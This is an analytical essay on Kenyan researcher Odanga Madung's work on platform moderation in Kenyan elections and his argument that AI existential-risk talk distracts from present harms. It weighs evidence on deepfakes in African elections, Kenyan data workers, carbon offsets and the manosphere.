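The wording of the announcements is stronger evidence for context bias. Madung found that Meta's statements before elections in Kenya, Nigeria and Ethiopia were nearly identical. Some repetition is reasonable, since a ban on lying about the date of a vote should apply everywhere, but it becomes a problem when nobody adapts the text. Brazilian researchers found that TikTok had translated parts of its American election policy into Portuguese and left in a passage on voting by mail, which Brazil doesn't have.

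Madung told Meta that its answers about investment in elections looked the same for different countries. The company repeated its statement that the 2024 elections were a top priority and that about 40,000 people worldwide worked on safety and security. This total doesn't show how many of them worked on any one country. He also asked why Meta's election efforts seemed to favour Facebook over WhatsApp, which has features for broadcasting to large audiences. Meta answered that WhatsApp works differently and needs its own rules, and that users see updates from a WhatsApp channel only if they choose to follow it.

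### Madung's remedies

In all three reports, Madung's first demand is that platforms disclose what they do in each election, when they start and stop, and how their algorithms spread political posts, so that outsiders can check which measures worked. Ricks and Madung (2024) pointed out in *Mozilla’s Elections Casebook* that the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers some access to platform data, but only for studying risks within the EU. They also wanted WhatsApp to share information about its groups without weakening encryption. The main objection is privacy, because data on who belongs to which group could expose activists even without the content of messages. Kambua (2026) described abductions and unlawful surveillance during Kenya's 2024 protests in *Kenya’s 2027 Elections Will Test Its Commitment to Digital and Media Rights*. Access would need strict limits on who could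 see the data.

He also wants companies to start working with local partners well before an election and continue after the result, since Kenya's last three presidential elections had all ended in court. The casebook's study of Liberia supports his view. In 2023 Meta relied on fact-checkers outside the country, and much of the election information on Facebook was missing or poor. But local fact-checkers who depend on a platform's funding cannot easily criticise it, and they may have to close if the funding stops.

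Madung calls for consistent enforcement focused on the political operatives with the largest audiences. This would be more practical than labelling every false post, but the companies would have to decide who counts as an operative, and they make mistakes. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, before the 2022 election Twitter suspended 22 accounts that had taken part in a protest campaign about food prices, and it never explained why. It is also uncertain whether better labelling would help. Madung noted that most research on labels comes from Western countries, and he asked platforms to let Kenyan researchers test them where trust in institutions is low.

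His most drastic proposal is that TikTok consider switching off its recommendations at sensitive times if it can't control what they spread. He cited as precedents Twitter turning off its trending section at times and Facebook turning off recommendations for groups. Those were secondary features, but the For You feed is the main way people use TikTok. Switching it off would also reduce the reach of the electoral commission and of journalists correcting rumours, and people could still find false videos by searching, as Madung did. A pause from polling day in 2022 until the Supreme Court ruled would have lasted about four weeks. He did not estimate the benefits or drawbacks.

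### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Meta has since moved away from the fact-checking it cited in its defence in 2022. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its partnerships with fact-checkers in the United States, as Sanders and Catalanello (2025) reported in *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*. It replaced them with Community Notes, where users write corrections that appear only if people with differing views agree they are helpful. CIPESA (2025), a digital policy group for East and Southern Africa, observed that the announcement did not mention Africa but expected the changes to reach the continent. TechCabal's *Meta’s fact-checking pivot may fuel disinformation and threaten hundreds of jobs* (2025) warned that PesaCheck and similar organisations might struggle without Meta's money.

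In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that the company's work with fact-checkers could end. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, asked it to keep both fact-checking and the notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

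The American results give the board good reason for concern. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculated that 1.4 million people had produced only about 50,000 published notes, or one for every 28 contributors. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found notes on 3 percent of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. If Meta brought the system to Kenya, a premature claim of victory would be a hard test for it, because supporters of rival candidates would have to agree on a correction within hours.

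TikTok now publishes removal figures for Kenya. According to allAfrica, TikTok took down 750,185 videos there between April and June 2026, 99.8 percent of them before anyone had reported them. That percentage covers only the videos TikTok removed, so it doesn't show how many TikTok missed. Ngugi (2026), in *Commerce and Adult Content Dominate as TikTok Takes Down 750,185 Kenyan Content*, noted that the breakdown by type of violation is global, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the Kenyan videos concerned politics, which is what Madung was asking for.

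Kenya's next election is on 10 August 2027. TikTok's known preparations so far are mainly talks and training. In March 2026 it discussed moderation and tools for detecting election misinformation with William Kabogo, the minister for the digital economy (Capital FM, *CS Kabogo Pushes for Stronger TikTok Regulation Ahead of Next Elections*, 2026). At a summit in Nairobi it pledged $200,000 in advertising credits for AI education across sub-Saharan Africa (Citizen Digital, *TikTok pledges Ksh.25.8M to boost AI media literacy in Sub-Saharan Africa*). It has also discussed election preparedness with the Media Council of Kenya (The Citizen, *TikTok tightens safety measures, deepens Africa partnerships*). Meta's plans for the 2022 election became public in late April of that year, so its plans for 2027 may not appear for some months.

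Kenyan institutions have been more active. The electoral commission has enlisted online creators to educate voters, as allAfrica reported in November 2026, and the government has ordered X, TikTok and Meta to establish a legal presence in Kenya. A local office could make the companies easier to hold to account but would also make them easier for the government to pressure. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal struck down two offences of publishing false information online. Temporary court orders also bar the government and mobile operators from shutting down the internet, though Kambua notes that a final ruling is still to come. *KICTANet Report Warns of Digital Governance Gaps* (Ngugi, 2026) says the Kenyan think tank KICTANet wants clear rules for political influencers instead of criminal penalties and shutdowns.

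## His views on AI, and the evidence for and against them

In August 2023 Madung set out his view of AI in a Guardian column titled "AI hysteria is a distraction". OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had brought generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, to the wider public in November 2022. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads had signed a statement in which they ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

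Madung thought people were worrying about the wrong AI risks. He argued that social media recommendation algorithms are already AI, and that they were spreading disinformation in Africa before ChatGPT was released. In his view, how content is distributed and received matters more than what generated it. He also argued that company leaders who warn of future danger get to define what safety means, and that this draws attention away from the harm their products do now. He thought African data workers, who label data or review harmful content for AI systems and platforms, made those products usable and suffer for it.

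He is right that recommendation algorithms count as AI, and a policy on AI in elections that covered only chatbots and fake videos would leave out the systems that choose what people see. But his main example went beyond his evidence. He wrote in the column that TikTok's algorithm had fed hundreds of disinformation videos to millions of Kenyans. His report from the previous year covered only 132 videos with about 4 million views, and he had no data from the For You feed. One person can account for many views, so the audience may have been much smaller than 4 million.

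His Twitter investigations only partly fit the argument, because people planned and posted those campaigns before the trending algorithm gave them a bigger audience.

### Do warnings about the future distract?

Madung was not the only critic to make this complaint in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on public debate about such risks, quotes a Nature editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". At the time, nobody had tested whether such talk drew attention away from present harms.

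*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they read.

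One result did fit Madung's view. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and the third experiment didn't reproduce it.

The experiments measured what ordinary people worry about just after reading a few headlines, whereas Madung's complaint was about who sets the agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

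Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at the agenda more directly. They accept that technology executives are prominent in AI policy, but think this comes from the wealth and power they already had. They note that academics and civil society figures also signed the 2023 statement, and that tobacco and energy executives usually played down risks. As evidence against the claim that politicians ignore present harms, they cite California's governor, who signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. Most of their examples are American, and one author works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. Their explanation also leaves much of Madung's complaint unanswered. Executives whose influence comes from wealth can still use it to decide what counts as safety, and Swoboda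 and colleagues concede that those who lobby for self-regulation could well distract from current harms.

In Africa, enthusiasm for AI seems more likely than fear of it to draw attention away from its current harms. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) analysed 35 speeches and statements by African governments, along with AI strategies from twelve countries and the African Union. The governments put adoption ahead of governance and proposed few measures against long-term risks. If officials are neglecting disinformation or the treatment of workers, a focus on preventing extinction is probably not the reason.

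Some African researchers want work on both kinds of risk. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, share Madung's concern about who defines safety. Britain, the United States, Japan and others set up AI safety institutes after a summit in 2023, but no African country had one when they wrote. Only 26.8 percent of the states in the data they used showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. They propose an African safety institute and a yearly African Union forum, so that Africans help shape the rules for advanced AI as well as for systems already in use.

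*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* is closer to Madung's view. It argues that rich countries' focus on existential risk attracts investment while poorer countries suffer the injustices, and it mentions Kenya's misinformation wars as a harm that predates today's chatbots. It doesn't dismiss existential risk, though. The distraction argument can't settle how dangerous advanced AI will be, because a warning can be correct even if it diverts attention from other harms.

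### Generative AI in African elections

The 2024 elections went much as Madung's column would have led readers to expect. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* (Van Damme, 2025), published by the civil society alliance CIVICUS, concluded that the feared "deepfake election" had not happened. It cites a count of 215 cases that year of election disinformation using deepfakes (AI-generated video, audio or images that convincingly imitate a real person) across 50 countries, or about four per country. It also cites a review of 78 political uses of AI, half of which showed no intent to deceive. In the Global South, cheapfakes, which are made with ordinary editing or a false caption, were more common. Most of the fakes in Madung's TikTok report were of this kind. In Namibia, people used cheapfakes to question whether Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah, now the president, was fit for office.

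These counts include only the fakes that somebody found. Monitors see little of what passes through private WhatsApp groups, and they probably miss more in African languages than in English. The tools have also improved. Van Damme notes that fakes made with the 2025 version of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, lack many of the flaws that gave earlier ones away.

Several African cases support the view that a fake needs a good distributor. The most-shared piece of AI content in South Africa's 2024 election was a video in which Donald Trump appeared to endorse uMkhonto weSizwe, the party of former president Jacob Zuma. The party already had a large following and, according to DW, circulated the video itself. In Ghana, Segun and colleagues report, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to a self-described youth organisation that had used the chatbot to write comments on its own posts. The comments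 made the group look more popular, as sock puppets did for the Kenyan campaigns Madung investigated.

Segun and colleagues also write that AI-altered audio inflamed ethnic tensions in Kenya's 2022 election. They cite a BBC article about misinformation on candidates' academic qualifications, so their claim is weak evidence that AI-generated content mattered in that election.

Uganda's January 2026 election fits Madung's argument less well. The clearest case in *The Evolving Role of Deepfakes in Shaping Gendered Disinformation Targeting Women* (Nyamwire and Iyer, 2026) is a TikTok video from May 2025 that used AI to imitate the voice of the Speaker of Parliament. She appeared to attack the president, days before she collected nomination forms for a senior post in his party. A university student pleaded guilty to making and sharing the video. Before generative AI, few students could have produced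 a recording that sounded like her, though anyone could have invented a quotation. The clip also depended on TikTok for its audience.

Another Ugandan case shows that a deepfake can hurt a candidate once it reaches her family and the voters in her constituency, even if few other people see it. Somebody put the face of a young woman running for a youth seat onto another person's body in a compromising video. Her supporters called it a fake, and critics then spread a rumour that she had leaked it herself.

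Nyamwire and Iyer don't measure how common deepfakes were or whether they changed any votes. Some of their material isn't about AI. In Cameroon, which voted in October 2025, much of the abuse they describe was sexist insults and unproven allegations of affairs and embezzlement. One woman there dropped out of politics after online bullying, but the report doesn't link her withdrawal to a deepfake.

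Generative AI may also matter because it can produce propaganda faster, more cheaply and in far larger amounts than teams of paid people can, as the Institute for Security Studies' *Deepfakes are helping Africa’s strongmen stay in power* argues. The article describes hundreds of fake clips glorifying Ibrahim Traoré, Burkina Faso's military ruler, including invented endorsements from pop stars. But a Burkinabe researcher quoted in it attributes Traoré's online success to platforms that "reward spectacle", which is close to Madung's explanation.

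Madung's Twitter reports help show how much money AI could save a client. Each participant earned $10 to $15 per campaign. Because the organisers supplied the messages, this money paid mainly for people and accounts, so a program that only wrote tweets would have saved very little. A program that also ran the accounts would have replaced the participants. The operator who used Claude to mass-produce Kenyan political posts had gone part of the way towards this. The column's argument depends on a distinction between making content and distributing it, which is hard to draw when one program does both.

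Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that anyone was running fully autonomous networks of this kind at scale. They expect people and AI to share the work at first, with people contributing local knowledge, credibility and access to accounts while the software translates and varies the messages. They cite a state-backed campaign whose operators published more articles after adopting AI, with no loss of credibility detected in a survey experiment.

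Online campaigns of any kind still have limited direct reach in Africa. About 36 percent of people in the region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 percent worldwide, and radio was the most widely used source of news in a survey of 38 countries. But journalists, politicians and religious leaders are among those online, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that people who are online can pass a false story on to everyone else. The organisers of Kenya's paid hashtag campaigns hoped their messages would spread in the same way.

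*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the war in Sudan, argues that suspicion of deepfakes leads people to reject genuine recordings. Generative AI causes this harm even when nobody has made a fake. This supports Madung's emphasis on how people receive material, but it is also a reason to take the new tools more seriously than his headline suggests.

### Data workers in Kenya

Madung's claim about data workers has the strongest evidence. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in January 2023 that workers in Nairobi employed by Sama, an outsourcing firm, had taken home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling text for OpenAI. They read descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and suicide to train a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Sama said that this rate also covered its other costs, and that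 workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax.

The filter helped make ChatGPT fit for public release, so the column's description of workers who made the products usable is accurate in this case. But their low pay doesn't depend on whether executives' warnings about the future are sincere, and it would be just as serious a problem if the warnings were right.

The main court cases concern Facebook. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator at Sama's Nairobi office, sued Sama and Meta in 2022 over pay and working conditions, and more than 180 other moderators brought a case in 2023 after losing their jobs. Meta argued that, as a foreign company, it was outside the Kenyan courts' power. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and let the cases go ahead. The ruling was important for outsourced workers elsewhere, but it didn't decide whether either company had broken the law.

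### Carbon offsets and AI companies

At Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, Madung moved from AI's effect on information to its demand for energy and land. His project description at Harvard Kennedy School criticizes carbon offsets, which companies buy to fund projects elsewhere that avoid or absorb carbon dioxide, counting the result against their own emissions. He alleges that offset schemes backed by AI companies turn land into a commodity, push Indigenous knowledge aside and take decisions away from the people who live there. He calls this a new form of colonialism that takes advantage of weak government, and argues that generative AI makes it worse because it needs ever more energy and resources.

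A project in Kenya's northern rangelands shows how this could work. According to Sozai's *How Big Tech's carbon offsets are threatening Kenyans*, a video transcript, Meta and Netflix invested millions in a scheme to store carbon in the soil by controlling where and when livestock graze. Nomadic herders have moved through the area for centuries in search of pasture, and the scheme only works if they follow its grazing plan. Many said they had never heard of it. A lawsuit argued that communities had not had a proper say, and challenged the sale of the carbon credits and the legality of the conservancies, the local bodies that manage the land.

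Other research supports the general criticism of offsets. REDD-Monitor's *The carbon land grab in Kenya* reports that companies from the Global North developed 30 of the 36 Kenyan projects in a database compiled by the Dutch research group SOMO. In *Forest Carbon Offsetting in Kenya*, Bini, Albertazzi and colleagues studied 24 forest projects from 2010 to 2024 and found flawed methods and often extremely unequal benefits.

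The link to AI is the least developed part of Madung's case, though. Neither study is about AI companies. Netflix is a streaming service, and Meta had a large carbon footprint before generative AI. To establish the link, he would need to trace credits from particular projects to companies whose emissions grew because of AI.

Defenders of carbon offsets say they bring money to places that badly need it. The Africa Carbon Markets Initiative, an industry-backed programme that SOMO criticises, promises $6 billion a year for the continent by 2030. Think Global Health's *Improving Kenya's Carbon Market to Support Health and Climate* describes Mikoko Pamoja, a community project that has protected mangroves on Kenya's south coast since 2013 and supports 1,350 families. The project stores 3,000 tonnes of carbon a year, and credits sell for $25.30 a tonne. Selling all of a year's credits would raise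 about $76,000, or $56 per family. The sum is modest, but it matters locally because the project has paid for improvements in health and sanitation.

Kenya's government is also more active than the colonial comparison suggests, though it may still fail the herders. President Ruto has called carbon offsets the country's "next significant export". According to allAfrica's *The Death of Koko Networks*, the state refused to authorise credits from Koko, a cooking-fuel company that later closed, because the company had tried to claim Kenya's entire allocation in one type of carbon market. Rules from 2024 require projects to give communities at least 40 percent of the revenue, although critics quoted in Big3Africa's *Carbon Credits Are Reshaping Land Rights in Kenya, Critics Warn* doubt that officials will enforce them.

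The Harvard page describes a research plan. It states the harms as facts before presenting any data, so they are best read as Madung's hypothesis.

### Misinformation and the manosphere

In October 2025 Madung gave an interview for Carnegie Council's *Misinformation and the Global Manosphere, with Odanga Madung* (2025). The manosphere is a loose network of influencers who tell young men that women's empowerment is to blame for their problems. Madung said a young man might enter it after going online to learn about fitness, money or sport, when recommendation algorithms lead him to influencers who mix such advice with hostility to women. Many young Kenyan men feel left behind, and their grievances make the message attractive.

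Madung said that Kenya ranks third in the English-speaking world for manosphere activity on X, behind the United States and Britain. He didn't explain how he measured this, and he published his research under a pseudonym for fear of a backlash, which makes it hard for others to check. His account of the algorithm's role is plausible, but confirming it would take data on what platforms recommended to these men. His TikTok report also lacked this kind of data.

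He had become more cautious in his claims about the effects of disinformation. In January 2023, after rioters stormed government buildings in Brazil, he had written in the Guardian that platforms made it alarmingly easy to incite insurrections and coups. He now thought this incomplete because "movements are still hard", whichever side they are on. He also said it was no use telling people they had voted a certain way because of misinformation, since they wouldn't listen.

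His newer concern was that platforms help authoritarian governments regain control after protests, through surveillance and by setting people against each other. In Kenya, he said, the young protesters of 2024 had rejected tribal politics, but online debate had quickly gone back to it. The research he mentioned appears to be a study by Odipo Dev and the group Tribeless Youth. Nation's *How the internet is retribalising our country* reports the study's projection that ethnic rhetoric online would rise by more than 50 percent in a year. The Standard's *How social media is fuelling Kenya's tribal fault lines* cites a Code for Africa report that also describes social media amplifying ethnic hostility before the 2027 election, particularly against Somalis. Madung blamed the design of the platforms, but politicians also appeal to ethnic loyalty as an election approaches, and a count of hostile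 posts can't separate the two causes.

He has also changed his mind about how to argue for regulation. He told Carnegie Council that he prefers to treat technology companies as businesses that harm consumers, because rules against scams and misleading advertising could win support from rival parties. The idea is practical, but he supported it with a doubtful number. He said that at least 30 percent of online advertising is fraudulent, and concluded that 30 percent of Google's advertising revenue comes from fraud. Even if the first figure is right, the second doesn't follow, because the rate could differ widely between companies.

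### AI in elections as his next subject

At the Shorenstein Center, Madung plans to research and report on AI's emerging role in African elections and government. The plan is consistent with his column, in which he described the alarm about AI as hysteria but objected to neglecting the AI already at work in elections. The new project can cover recommendation algorithms as well as generated content.

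His emphasis has changed more than his argument. He treated generative AI mostly as a distraction in the 2023 column, but in the carbon project he treats it as a cause of harm in its own right. He has kept his focus on present damage and corporate power, and in the 2025 interview he still blamed recommendation algorithms for drawing people towards extreme views. In his two fellowship plans, he does not withdraw his claim that distribution matters more than the tool that made the content.

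Madung could test that claim during Kenya's 2027 election by comparing how far AI-generated and human-made falsehoods travel when accounts of similar size post them. If both travel equally far, that would support his emphasis on distribution, though he would also have to check whether AI had increased the total number of falsehoods. To find out how much the algorithms contributed, he would need the data on users' feeds that he lacked in 2022.
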